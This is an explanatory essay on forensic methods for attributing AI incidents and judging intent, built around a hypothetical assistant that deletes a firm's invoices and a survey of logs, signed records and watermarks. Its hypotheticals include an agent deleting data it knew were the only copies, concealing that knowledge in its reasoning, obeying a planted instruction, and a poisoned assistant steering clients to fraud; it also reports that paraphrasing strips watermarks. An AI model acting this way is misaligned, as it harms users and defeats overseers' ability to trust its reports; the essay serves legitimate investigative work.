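# How to attribute an AI incident to a model and judge whether it acted deliberately

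## What investigators ask after an AI incident, and how forensic science frames such questions

Attributing an AI incident means establishing which AI system was involved in a harm, what it did, whether it acted deliberately, and which people or organisations are accountable for the result. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the full definition, which covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights and of certain legal duties, and damage to property, communities or the environment, so a wiped database can qualify.

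In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) asked whether the AI system caused the incident, and why. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) want investigators to reconstruct what the system did and why, and to determine who or what was responsible. These questions became pressing in July 2026, after a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a UK AI Security Institute test whose effects reached a real software project.

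Answering one of these questions may help little with the others, as an invented case shows. At 2:14 a.m., a short script deletes three years of a client's invoices from an accounting firm's server. The firm uses an AI assistant, and the company that runs the underlying model finds in its records that the model wrote this script, character for character, at 2:13. That leaves very little doubt about which model wrote the script.

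The firm still doesn't know whether the assistant ran the script or an employee pasted it into a terminal. If the assistant ran it, a partner may have told it to clear out an old folder, or an outsider may have planted an instruction in a file it was reading. The assistant may have mistaken the invoices for duplicates, or it may have worked out that they were the only copies and deleted them anyway. Whether the firm, the assistant's vendor or the model's developer owes the client anything depends on these facts and on contracts and law. Even an employee who watched the assistant delete the files may not know which of several models the vendor was using that night.

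### Models, agents and their records

A model here is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in response. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly. A developer may run thousands of copies (instances) at once, each with different instructions, so "the model did it" is ambiguous until someone says which copy.

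An agent is a system built around a model that carries out tasks by acting on the world, for example by running code or buying things. Ezell and colleagues use the term "scaffolding" for the ordinary code between the model and its tools, which assembles the model's inputs and passes its outputs along. Scaffolding can cause trouble by itself. For example, a programming agent may leave a bug in place because the scaffolding left some error messages out of the model's input. Developers usually also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every use of their product.

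A transcript is the record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, messages and actions in one run. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the part a model writes while working out what to do. Investigators can't count on having either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the full text a model is working from is usually lost once the request ends, unless someone was logging it. The model's weights last for years, but they mostly stay with the developer. The people who first notice the harm therefore often lack the evidence that would best explain it.

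### Propositions and the likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists handle this kind of uncertainty by comparing two propositions, which are true-or-false statements about what happened that cannot both be true. In the invoice case, the proposition might be "the assistant ran the script" and the alternative "an employee ran the script". The scientists ask how probable the findings would be if the proposition were true, and how probable the same findings would be if the alternative were true. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio (LR). An LR above 1 supports the proposition over the alternative, an LR below 1 supports the alternative, and an LR of exactly 1 favors neither.

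The LR is not the probability that the assistant ran the script. Getting to that takes a starting point, the prior odds, which express how the two propositions compared before the findings came in. Bayes' rule connects the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, write it out in full. With E for the findings, I for the background information, and H₁ and H₂ for the two propositions, it reads:

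Pr(H₁ | E, I) / Pr(H₂ | E, I) = [Pr(H₁ | I) / Pr(H₂ | I)] × [Pr(E | H₁, I) / Pr(E | H₂, I)]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that, before anyone looks at the server, an employee seems three times as likely as the assistant to have run the script. The prior odds on the assistant are 1 to 3. The server log then turns out to show that the command came through the assistant's own account. Say there is a 90% chance of seeing this if the assistant ran the script and a 3% chance if an employee did, since staff occasionally borrow that account. The LR is 0.90 / 0.03 = 30. The posterior odds are 30 to 3, or 10 to 1, which makes a probability of 10/11, about 91%. (All these numbers are made up.)

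A huge LR can still leave a proposition improbable. Hicks and colleagues give an example in which an LR of 1 million and prior odds of 1 to 10 million yield a posterior probability of 9%. They also describe a doping case in which the DNA in a urine sample was not the athlete's but resembled hers. The laboratory judged the result about a billion times more probable if her sister had supplied the urine than if an unrelated person had, and reported a 99.9999999% probability that the sister was the source. The athlete's lawyer replied that the athlete had no sister. (She had a half-sister.) The LR of about a billion was justified, but converting it into a probability that the sister was the source required information about the family that no DNA test supplies.

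This is why forensic scientists try to report only the LR and leave the prior odds to the court, which hears the rest of the evidence. When an AI company investigates its own incident, the same team often judges the findings and decides how plausible each explanation was beforehand, so it has even more reason to record the two judgments separately.

### The hierarchy of propositions

The other half of the method concerns which propositions to weigh. It was developed in the late 1990s at the Forensic Science Service, the now-disbanded laboratory service for England and Wales. Jackson, Aitken and Roberts (2014), in *Case Assessment and Interpretation of Expert Evidence*, trace it to two pressures. Appeal courts had overturned a series of convictions from the 1970s, including those of the Birmingham Six, partly because scientific evidence at trial had been misleading or unreliable. Police forces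 had also begun to pay for forensic tests directly, so they wanted to know what a test would do for their case. Cook, Evett, Jackson, Jones and Lambert published the hierarchy of propositions in 1998 as part of the response.

The original hierarchy of propositions has three levels. Source-level propositions concern where a trace came from, activity-level propositions concern what somebody did, and offence-level propositions concern whether somebody committed a crime. Later authors added a sub-source level. The examples below follow the University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions*.

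| Level | Proposition | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | The defendant committed murder | The defendant did not commit murder |
| Activity | The defendant fired the gun | The defendant did not fire the gun |
| Source | The glass on the defendant's clothing came from the smashed window | The glass came from some other source |
| Sub-source | The DNA on the claimant's clothing came from the defendant | The DNA came from someone else |

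The sub-source level exists because DNA profiling became more sensitive. Early profiling needed a fairly large stain, so a scientist could safely assume that the profile came from, say, the blood in it. Newer methods can produce a profile from specks too small to identify as any particular body fluid, so the scientist can address whose DNA it is but not whose blood it is. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the current guidance for England and Wales, applies this level only to human biological material.

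Scientists need more information about the case to address higher-level questions. According to the University of Dundee's *Activity level propositions*, gunshot residue on a sleeve may not help a court decide whether the wearer fired a gun unless the scientist also knows the circumstances and how commonly such particles turn up, transfer and persist. The boundaries between levels are loose, and "Mr A stabbed Mr B" could sit at the activity or the offence level. Hicks and colleagues advise practitioners to state the issue in plain words first and not worry if it doesn't fit a single level.

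Sometimes identifying the source of a trace more or less settles what activity took place. If the glass on the defendant's jacket came from the smashed window, a jury may need little else to conclude that he was there when it broke. But that conclusion depends on there being no other good explanation for the glass, and Jackson and colleagues work through a hypothetical robbery where another good explanation exists.

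Two masked men break into a couple's bedroom, and one of them ties the woman's wrists with tights she had worn to a busy pub that evening. Police arrest a suspect and ask the laboratory to look for his DNA on a piece cut from the tights. A full match could give a likelihood ratio (LR) of around a billion at the sub-source level, which concerns only whose DNA it is. But the suspect says he was in the same pub and brushed against the legs of a woman in tights on the stairs, and the victim confirms that a man touched her legs that night. His DNA could now be on the tights whether or not he was the robber, so the match alone no longer distinguishes between those two propositions.

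The amount and location of his DNA might separate the two explanations. A man who pulls fabric tight around someone's wrists should leave more DNA than a man who brushes past, and leave it in different places. The scientist would want to sample the whole garment, but the police have sent only one piece. Even with the full garment, the findings might favour the prosecution by a factor of far less than a billion, because the question is now how his DNA got there. Evett, Gill and colleagues (2002), in *Interpreting small quantities of DNA*, likewise concluded from actual cases that the inference about whose DNA it is can be overwhelming while the inference about who the offender is stays tentative.

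Scientists can put numbers on activity-level propositions by re-enacting each competing account and recording the results. Alviar, Wickenheiser and Hall (2026), in *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, did this for the knife sheath that police found where four University of Idaho students were killed, which carried DNA matching the suspect, Bryan Kohberger. They compared two ways his DNA could have reached the sheath's metal snap. Either he touched it, or he shook hands with someone else who then touched it. They tested each route twenty times with artificial fingerprints containing a known amount of DNA, and twenty times with real hands. Direct touch left significantly more of the person's DNA, and more often made that person the main contributor to the profile. People investigating an AI agent can in principle do something similar more easily, by rerunning the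 model under the conditions each account describes, provided the developer hasn't updated or retired it.

Moving up a level doesn't always weaken the evidence. In another hypothetical from Jackson and colleagues, someone stamps on a woman's head outside a nightclub. Blood on the suspect's shoe matches the victim (LR 1,000) and the sole matches a mark on her face (LR 50). If the findings are independent, their combined LR is 50,000. At the activity level the scientist can also use the pattern of the bloodstains, which is little help in telling whose blood it was but a good deal of help in telling how it got onto the shoe. The pattern has a probability of 0.75 if this shoe did the stamping and 0.002 if another shoe did, an LR of 375, which raises the total to nearly 19 million.

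Applying this hierarchy to AI incidents is a proposal, and no published work seems to have done it yet. The closest work in forensic science may be Vink's 2025 thesis, *Follow the trace*, which evaluates digital as well as physical findings at the activity level. Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead classify AI investigations by what the investigator can access. In their running example, an AI assistant at a financial advice firm begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's developer, who has the weights and training data, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has only logs and prompts, and reaches medium confidence about how its deployment contributed. A regulator who sees mainly the outputs has only low confidence.

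That grading is useful, and access limits what anyone can find out, but the grading doesn't separate claims by what they are about. The developer could be right about the poisoned examples and still not know who, if anyone, asked for a particular transaction.

### Investigating and evaluating

Forensic scientists also distinguish investigation from evaluation, which are easily confused. In an investigation, they start from the findings and suggest possible explanations, such as where a trace came from or what sequence of events produced it. The list is open-ended, and nobody has yet weighed the explanations against each other. To evaluate the findings, they take two propositions and ask how probable the findings are under each. Ideally they settle both propositions before they know the results, so that they aren't tempted to write one to fit.

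The trial of Barry George shows what can go wrong. A jury convicted him in 2001 of shooting the British television presenter Jill Dando, based partly on a single particle of firearms residue recovered from his coat pocket almost a year after the murder. The jurors heard that the particle was consistent with having come from the cartridge used in the killing, which was a possible explanation for it. Years later, the prosecution's firearms expert met Ian Evett, who helped develop the hierarchy, and they estimated the probability of finding such a particle at 1 in 100 whether or not George was the killer, giving an LR of 1. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2007, the judge at the retrial excluded the particle, and the second jury acquitted him.

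Jackson and colleagues add that a trace this small may still be useful early in an investigation. Under the Forensic Science Service's guidelines, low levels of residue had no evidential value, but residue on a discarded glove, for example, might still give detectives a significant lead.

The published frameworks for AI incidents are mostly investigative. Ezell and colleagues describe theirs as a way to generate hypotheses about causes, and they match each hypothesis with the records needed to test it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list possible causes, from poisoned data and planted instructions to a faithfully functioning model that does harm without any attack. Both are good places to start. In the invoice case, they might lead someone to suggest that the assistant thought the files were duplicates, and the transcript might well be consistent with that. To evaluate the suggestion, someone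 must also ask how probable the same transcript would be if the assistant had worked out that these were the only copies.

Evaluation has an upper limit too, since forensic experts leave the offence level to the court. The Forensic Science Regulator's reason is that terms such as "wounding", "recklessness" and "dishonesty" have technical meanings in law, so an expert can give evidence of a wound but not infer a legal wounding. The guidance forbids experts to answer the offence-level question but doesn't forbid them to address offence-level propositions, and it advises that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers". *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* takes the stricter position that forensic scientists offer no opinions at this level.

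Hicks and colleagues find the legal reason incomplete. They argue that a scientist should give an opinion on the findings and never on the propositions, whatever the level, so this rule doesn't set the offence level apart. Scientists usually stay below that level because they have nothing to add there. In many cases the difference between an activity and an offence is intent or consent, and DNA carries no information about either.

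This second reason doesn't fully carry over to AI agents. A transcript may contain the agent's own reasoning about the files it was about to delete, and investigators may be able to run the model again with one fact changed to see whether it still deletes them. Either could provide evidence of what the agent took to be true and what it was trying to do, though the results may be hard to interpret. The original hierarchy puts intent at the offence level, together with guilt. For an AI incident, intent should arguably have its own level, where technical findings can count for or against it, while courts and regulators decide who is liable.

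## Writing competing propositions for an AI incident

After the invoices disappear, someone at the accounting firm will probably say that the AI went rogue. Nobody can weigh evidence for that as it stands, because it combines several claims: that the assistant deleted the files, that nobody had asked it to, that it knew what it was deleting, and perhaps that whoever built it is to blame. The logs could show that the assistant deleted the files while the transcript suggests that it didn't know what they were. An investigator who has only asked whether the AI went rogue has no good way to report both findings.

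So she has to take the charge apart. She writes each claim as a plain sentence about what happened, finds out who disputes it, and writes down what that person thinks happened instead. Whatever nobody disputes goes into the background information, where it applies to both sentences equally. She then sorts the pairs by level and asks of each pair what she would expect to find if one sentence were true, and what if the other were. If the answers come out the same, either the sentences are too vague or the evidence within reach can't separate them. For the invoice case, the result might look like this:

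| Level | Not in dispute | Proposition | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A language model wrote the script | The developer's model wrote the script, in the copy serving the firm that night | Another company's model, which the vendor also used, wrote the script |
| Activity | The developer's model wrote the script | The assistant ran the script | An employee pasted the script into a terminal and ran it |
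| Intent | The assistant ran the script, and nobody had told it to delete invoices | The assistant took the invoices to be the only copies and deleted them anyway | The assistant took the invoices for duplicates |
| Responsibility | The assistant deleted the invoices without asking anyone to confirm | The vendor delivered the assistant without the confirmation step its contract required | The vendor delivered the confirmation step and the firm switched it off |

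Each row presupposes something that the row above left open. This keeps the sentences short, but an uncertain answer in one row can be treated as fact in the next.

The activity level usually needs a further pair of propositions, because it covers both what the system did and whose instructions it acted on. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and sorts an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started itself, and those that are indeterminate. The first three categories can serve as propositions, but "indeterminate" can't, because it describes the investigator's knowledge rather than the agent's action. For example, "A partner told the assistant to clear out old folders, and it read this as including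 the invoices" is a reasonable alternative to "the assistant decided to delete the invoices without any instruction that could cover them".

At the responsibility level, investigators can weigh evidence on both propositions without deciding who is liable, because whether a product had a confirmation step is a question of fact.

### What makes a good pair

The propositions in a pair must exclude each other. *Activity level DNA evidence evaluation* (Kokshoorn, Blankers and colleagues, 2017) gives this rule and several others, drawn from forensic casework. Lists of possible causes often break this rule. In the financial assistant case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the possible causes include an instruction planted in the assistant's input and a weakness in the checks on its transaction tool. Both could be true, and the unauthorised transaction may have needed both. An investigator who treated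 them as competing propositions would find the planted instruction and wrongly stop looking at the checks.

A pair of propositions doesn't have to cover every possibility, but it must cover the accounts people are putting forward. *Activity Level Testimony in U.S. Courts* (Hunt, 2025) cites a federal case, *United States v. Johnston*, about DNA on a defendant's bedding. The defence theory was that the DNA came from his children. The prosecution's alternative proposition was that it came from unknown, unrelated people, which the court found had nothing to do with the parties' actual dispute. Close relatives share much of their DNA, so an LR calculated against strangers can be very large and still do little to rule out the children.

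The same error could produce an impressive number in the invoice case. Suppose the server log shows that the deletion began exactly on the minute, with nobody logged in. The investigator puts the chance of this at 3% if the assistant ran the script and 0.1% if an employee did, for an LR of 30. But the server also has a scheduler that runs any script it finds in a certain folder, and the assistant had saved its script there. If the scheduler ran it, the chance of the same log is 90%. With all three accounts equally likely beforehand, the probability that the assistant ran the script itself is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.001 + 0.90), or about 3%. The LR of 30 was correct, but it compared two accounts that were both probably wrong. (These numbers are invented, as are the others for the invoice case below.)

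Putting "not" in front of the proposition rarely solves this, even though the two sentences then cover everything, because nobody can assign a probability to the findings without knowing what happened instead. Taylor, Kokshoorn and Biedermann (2018), in *Evaluation of forensic genetics findings given activity level propositions*, give the example of a rape charge. "The accused did not rape the victim" could mean that she consented, that someone else raped her, or that no rape took place, and a scientist would expect different DNA results in each case. For the robbery and the tights, the Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence* similarly replaces "S is not the intruder who tied W's hands" with "some intruder other than S tied W's hands". "The assistant did not delete the invoices deliberately" also needs to be replaced with a specific alternative. The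 assistant may have thought the invoices were duplicates, or it may have meant to delete a different folder and given the tool the wrong name, and the transcript would probably look different in each case.

In a criminal case, the defence is supposed to supply the alternative proposition. In *Questions, propositions and assessing different levels of evidence*, Hughes and Rhodes (2018) report that in their voice-comparison work in Britain, they receive a well-formed defence proposition in fewer than 5% of criminal cases. It generally arrives very close to the trial, whereas they normally write their reports six weeks to 18 months before it, so they mostly have to write the alternative themselves.

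People investigating an AI agent are worse off, because no lawyer speaks for the agent. They can ask it what happened, but its answer is one more finding they have to explain. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, treats such self-reports as artifacts, not testimony. The companies involved will argue for some alternative explanations but perhaps not for others. A developer has an obvious incentive to suggest that a competitor's model wrote the script, but it may be less willing to argue that its own model can't tell an original from a duplicate.

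### Explanations and propositions

A proposition comes from the circumstances of the case and what the parties say happened, whereas an explanation is made to account for the findings. *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities* (Biedermann, Champod and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a defendant who hears the DNA results and then, to account for them, suggests that he spat on his hand and touched a bench where the victim later sat. Kokshoorn and colleagues point out that once a proposition includes the results, the probability of those results given the proposition becomes one.

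For AI agents, the most troublesome explanation is that the agent was hiding what it knew. Suppose the assistant called the invoices duplicates in its reasoning trace, and an investigator writes the proposition as "the assistant knew that these were the only copies, and called them duplicates to cover itself". The trace then has a probability of 1 under that proposition, because the proposition already includes it. If an honestly mistaken assistant would write the same thing 70% of the time, the LR is 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 in favour of deliberate deletion, even though the trace appears to support an honest mistake. In principle, the investigator can correct for this by giving the more elaborate story a lower prior, but it's easy to forget.

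With the cover-up removed, the proposition is only that the assistant believed the invoices were the only copies and deleted them anyway. The investigator then has to estimate how often an assistant that had done this would describe them as duplicates. If she estimates 5%, the LR is 0.05 / 0.7, or about 0.07, which favours the honest mistake by 14 to 1. Someone who thinks this model often misstates its reasons can argue for a higher figure, and others can check the evidence for that.

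Some explanations are harder to spot because they use technical terms. Taylor and colleagues reject "the DNA is the result of secondary transfer" as a proposition because it assumes the DNA was found and names a mechanism instead of something a person did. "The output resulted from a prompt injection" has the same defect. A better proposition is "An outsider put an instruction in a file that the assistant read". They also warn against "pseudo-activity" propositions such as "the person of interest was in recent contact with the victim", which sound like claims about conduct when the scientist has assessed only how rare the DNA profile is. "The model was involved in the deletion" would be equivalent if investigators have established only that the model wrote the script.

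Explanations are useful in an investigation, but *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics*, by Gill, Hicks and colleagues, advises experts against listing them in court. In their example, a woman faces trafficking charges over a package found in her handbag at an airport. She says she never handled it and someone must have slipped it in. An expert reports a high likelihood ratio for the presence of her DNA, then adds that it could have got onto the package directly or from the bag. The court then has a large number for the presence of her DNA, which she may not dispute, but none for whether she handled the package.

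Forensic scientists disagree about how strictly to keep findings out of propositions. Hughes and Rhodes describe an exchange that began with a shoe mark example. An expert sees that the mark came from a Nike Air Max and writes the alternative as "another Nike Air Max made the mark", which discards the evidence that the make matches the suspect's shoe. Critics replied that, in voice comparison, an alternative covering speakers of every sex and language can inflate the likelihood ratio. Hughes and Rhodes conclude that features such as accent are evidence the expert should weigh.

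The table's first row has the same problem. It assumes that a language model wrote the script, which is fine if everyone accepts that. If the investigator assumed it because the code looked machine-written, she should instead weigh the code's appearance as evidence that a model, rather than a human, wrote it.

Writing the propositions before seeing the results would prevent much of this, but it often isn't possible. Kokshoorn and colleagues admit that in practice the findings usually come first. At the source level the findings generally have to come first, because the scientist needs to know, for example, how many people's DNA is in the sample. AI investigators will usually have read the transcript before they write any propositions.

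In teaching slides on digital evidence, Casey (2025) describes a useful sequence in which investigators form hypotheses from their first observations, predict what else they would find if each were true, and then look for it. In the invoice case, they might predict that if the assistant knew these were the only copies, it had earlier searched for backups and found none. They would write down this prediction before opening the record of its searches. If new information later leads them to revise the two propositions, they can record the change and evaluate the findings again.

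### Is the dispute about the actor or the activity?

A well-written pair of propositions can still address the wrong dispute. Kokshoorn and colleagues distinguish cases where the parties agree that the harmful act took place but dispute who did it from cases where they dispute whether it took place at all. They check whether the defence claims that no criminal act occurred, that someone else committed it, or that the accused had a legitimate activity or connection that could explain the trace. A defence can combine these claims.

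Kokshoorn and colleagues show how much this matters with a made-up case. The prosecution says someone committed a crime wearing a baseball cap and left it at the scene. The accused says the cap was his but somebody stole it two weeks earlier. They assume a 90% chance of recovering DNA from whoever wore the cap during the crime and, because the cap looks recently washed, only a 10% chance of recovering any from the accused's earlier use. The laboratory finds the accused's DNA and nobody else's.

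Suppose first that the defence denies there was any crime, and the prosecution denies the innocent story about the cap. Then the LR is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If instead both sides accept that there was a crime and disagree about who committed it, the LR is

0.9 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 90

The extra factor of ten comes from the DNA that isn't there. Some other criminal would have left DNA nine times out of ten, and the laboratory found none. If the laboratory finds a mixture of the accused's DNA and a stranger's, the LR is still 9 when the dispute concerns the activity but falls to about 4.7 when it concerns the actor, because the stranger may be the criminal. (This last figure also assumes a 50% chance of unrelated background DNA.)

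All three positions could come up in the invoice case:

- The vendor may say that nothing was deleted, because the assistant moved the invoices to an archive and the firm's software lost track of them. Whether an employee was logged in that night is then beside the point.
- The vendor may accept the deletion but say that an employee did it. Now the absence of a login record counts. If an employee at a terminal would leave one nine times out of ten, and staff are rarely logged in at that hour otherwise, its absence multiplies the LR for the assistant by about ten.
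- The vendor may say that the assistant had opened the folder earlier that evening to prepare a statement, so its name in the access log shows very little.

An AI agent may also have a legitimate reason to act because someone with authority told it to. In that case, both sides accept that the agent did the act and disagree about whose instructions it was following, so this explanation needs its own pair of propositions.

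### Where AI incidents differ

A source-level proposition has to specify whether it concerns a model or one running copy of it. Two copies with the same weights, settings and input are equally likely to produce any given text, so the text alone gives an LR of exactly 1 between them. Standard DNA profiling likewise can't distinguish identical twins. Telling copies apart requires other evidence, such as the developer's record of which copy received each request.

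Models also change, unlike a suspect's DNA profile, which stays much the same between the crime and the arrest. A developer may update a model a week after an incident, and anyone who has the weights can retrain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that providers make such updates silently, and list proving which version was running as an unsolved problem. A proposition should therefore name the version and the date. If the weights are public, the alternatives should include a modified copy of the model. Otherwise an investigator may test the current version, find that it behaves well, and wrongly clear the one that was running during the incident.

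Agents working together strain the rule that propositions exclude each other, since "agent A did it" and "agent B did it" can both be true. It may also be hard to say that any single agent caused the harm. Sardianos and colleagues consider harm spread across interchangeable agents, where removing any one of them prevents nothing because another takes over. They propose comparing the effect of removing the whole group with the effects of removing its members one at a time:

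ρ = [v(all) − sum of v(each)] / v(all)

Here v is how much the probability of the harm falls when the investigator reruns the events without the agents in question. If each of three agents would have deleted the files if the others hadn't, v is 1 for the group and 0 for each member, so ρ is 1. If only one of them could have deleted the files, ρ is 0. When ρ is near 1, the investigator should write the propositions about the group.

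Covering intent requires the biggest change, because the original hierarchy has no separate level for it and Sardianos and colleagues leave criminal intent out. Vink's invented case about illegal files on a computer is closer to what an AI investigator needs. The proposition is that the owner, Mr X, knowingly downloaded the files. The alternative is that someone with remote access knowingly downloaded them and Mr X was unaware of them.

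This pair works as long as nobody suggests that Mr X downloaded the files by accident, because neither proposition covers that possibility. With an AI agent, such an accident will often be the main alternative, so one pair of propositions should address who acted and another what the actor believed. Vink's findings divide in a similar way. A payment from Mr X's bank account at the time of the download is mostly evidence about who was using the computer, while a media player's list of recently opened files is evidence about whether he knew what was on it.

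### The dispute over opinions above the source level

Even for DNA, many scientists are reluctant to evaluate findings at the activity level. Some argue that laboratory experiments never match the circumstances of a real case, or that nobody can assign a probability without hard numbers. Biedermann and colleagues answer that doctors prescribe drugs to patients who weren't in the trials, and that forecasters give a chance of rain for a day that happens only once. A scientist also doesn't need to know every detail of what allegedly happened, because she can vary the details she doesn't know and see whether the LR changes much.

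They also argue that variable results can be useful. In one set of experiments, breaking a window left between 44 and 241 fragments of glass on the person who broke it. Surveys of people who hadn't broken anything generally found no more than two matching fragments on a sweater. If police arrest someone two minutes after a break-in and find 80 fragments on his sweater, that is strong evidence despite the wide range. If the expert declines to say how probable the findings are under each account, jurors will have to judge this themselves, with less knowledge than she has. When she really can't tell, she can report a likelihood ratio of 1.

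This seems right for glass, where experiments have been done for both accounts. It's less convincing where the probabilities come mainly from one expert's judgment, and Biedermann and colleagues themselves rank published data well above personal experience.

Hunt, a senior policy adviser at the FBI Laboratory writing in a personal capacity, raises a legal objection that they don't address. Under US rules of evidence, an expert may assume facts when forming an opinion, but the party that calls the expert must support those facts with admitted evidence. The prosecution is the party most likely to call an expert, and it would then have to support the defence's proposition as well as its own.

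In Hunt's example, the prosecution says that a robber grabbed a woman's shirt, and the alternative is that the defendant had lightly touched her shoulder while greeting her. If no admitted evidence supports the greeting, the judge should exclude that proposition when the defence objects, along with the probability that depends on it and therefore the LR. Hunt concludes that US courts could admit such testimony in only a small number of cases. This argument is about what a jury may hear and doesn't dispute the reasoning itself.

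The objection about missing data is weaker for AI incidents while investigators still have the model, because replays can supply some of the data. Gruber and Hilgert couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically across runs, even when they held everything they controlled fixed. When asked to set a reminder, it might create a scheduled task or edit a file of notes. As with the glass, though, repeating the request many times would show how often each happens. The objection is much stronger if the developer has retired the model or nobody saved its inputs, because investigators must then rely on experience, and nobody has much experience of AI incidents yet.

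Hunt's objection matters less, at least for now, because many reports on AI incidents go to companies, regulators or the public, where courtroom rules of evidence don't apply. In a lawsuit between the accounting firm and the vendor, each side would have reason to offer evidence for its own version. A criminal trial of someone who deployed an agent and then stayed silent would be harder. Anyone whose report might end up in a US court should therefore look for something in the record to support each alternative, such as a door log showing that an employee was in the building. But an unproved alternative still belongs in the investigation, because the investigator's job includes testing it.

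## Deciding whether a given model produced the output

In the invoice case, the source-level dispute is whether the developer's model or another company's model wrote the deletion script. The best evidence is a record that one of those companies made at the time, but if the model ran on a private machine, there may be no record. Investigators can then, in roughly descending order of strength, look for a watermark in the text, calculate how probable the text is under each model, or compare its style with that of other scripts.

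### Logs and signed records

The developer searches its stored outputs for the script taken from the server. If it finds a match, the investigators learn which version of the model produced the text, for which account and when.

The strength of a hit depends on how distinctive the text is. Many models would write the same one-line command to delete a folder, and the developer might find that line in hundreds of accounts. But a second model is very unlikely to write the same forty-line script with the same odd variable names. Coincidence hardly matters for such a script, so a misleading hit would mean that someone altered the log or pasted another model's script into the assistant, which repeated it. Suppose these have a combined chance of 1 in 5,000, and the developer would find the record 98% of the time if its model did write the script. The LR is then 0.98 / 0.0002 = 4,900. Matching more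 characters can't raise it much, because a longer script is no harder to paste.

On the same numbers, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of about 1/50, which is good evidence that some other model wrote the script. But this assumes that the developer kept nearly all of its models' outputs. The developer can check this by searching for a sample of outputs it knows its models produced.

The developer also has a stake in the answer, so outsiders may want a record that it couldn't have changed later. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes such a record for images, audio and video. A signed manifest lists the file's origin and edits and includes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the file does. Anyone can check that the hash matches the file and that the signature traces back to a trusted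 organisation. Forging a manifest without the secret signing key is computationally infeasible, but a screenshot doesn't carry the manifest, and an insider with the key can sign a false one.

Copying a script out of a chat window would lose a manifest too. For text, it's probably more useful for the developer to sign each log entry when it's made, which would expose later changes but not an entry that was false from the start. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva also describe zero-knowledge attestation, which proves, without revealing the model's weights or the prompt, that an authorised model produced a file. Such proofs take tens of seconds for fairly small image models and still require a lot of computation for large generative ones.

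### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer adds while the model writes. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually pick each one at random from a weighted list. In the KGW scheme, a secret rule uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the software makes the green ones somewhat more likely. The detector uses the rule to count the green tokens in the text, then calculates how many standard deviations the count is above the number expected by chance.

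In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested KGW and two other schemes, Unigram and SynthID-Text. Unigram keeps the same green list throughout the text. Google's SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens and uses a secret key to choose between them. They tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text, not Google's production system. For each scheme, they generated 30 watermarked texts from 15 prompts. They then had a small model paraphrase these many times and kept the 846 paraphrases that changed the wording enough while staying close in meaning.

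| Scheme | Unedited watermarked texts detected | False detections in unwatermarked texts | Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text | 6 of 30 | 10 of 184 | 58 of 59 |

The SynthID-Text detector flags 20% of texts that carry the watermark and 5.4% of texts that don't, so a detection has a likelihood ratio (LR) of only about 3.7. KGW had no false detections in 237 texts, which is compatible with a true false-detection rate of up to 1.6%, so a detection has an LR of roughly 19 or more. Failing to detect a KGW watermark has an LR of about 0.7, which is very weak evidence that the watermark was never there.

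The texts were only 50 tokens long, which probably accounts for many of the misses. The KGW detector required the number of green tokens to be four standard deviations above chance. If half the vocabulary is green, that is 40 of 50 tokens (80%), but only 129 of 200 (about 65%). Tamim and Khan cite a larger study in which Liang and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in 99.8% of unedited texts and 49.8% of moderately paraphrased ones. So watermarks can be good evidence in a long text that nobody has edited.

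Tamim and Khan also assessed the three schemes against the Daubert criteria, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. All three passed on testability and peer review, failed on known error rates and controlling standards, and partly passed on general acceptance. Tamim and Khan then scored the schemes on a 60-point scale they built from these criteria and a US government guide to digital forensics. KGW scored 37 and SynthID-Text 35. Unigram scored 40, just enough to count as conditionally ready for forensic use. Tamim and Khan take Unigram's score as a warning about scoring by points, because its detector missed 83% of its watermarks.

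Paraphrasing a watermarked text after investigators have obtained it shouldn't weaken the evidence. If a defence lawyer paraphrases the prosecution's text and the detector no longer finds the watermark, that result applies only to the new text. The original still has as many green tokens (the ones the watermark favours) as before. Paraphrasing is a serious problem when it happens before investigators get the text.

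A detected mark can also mislead. A model trained on watermarked outputs may inherit the watermark, and an attacker may forge it.

### The model's own token probabilities

Developers have commercial reasons not to watermark. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) cites an internal OpenAI survey in which about 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The paper's own test works without a watermark, but it requires the text, the prompt, and the probability that the suspected model, A, gives to every possible next token.

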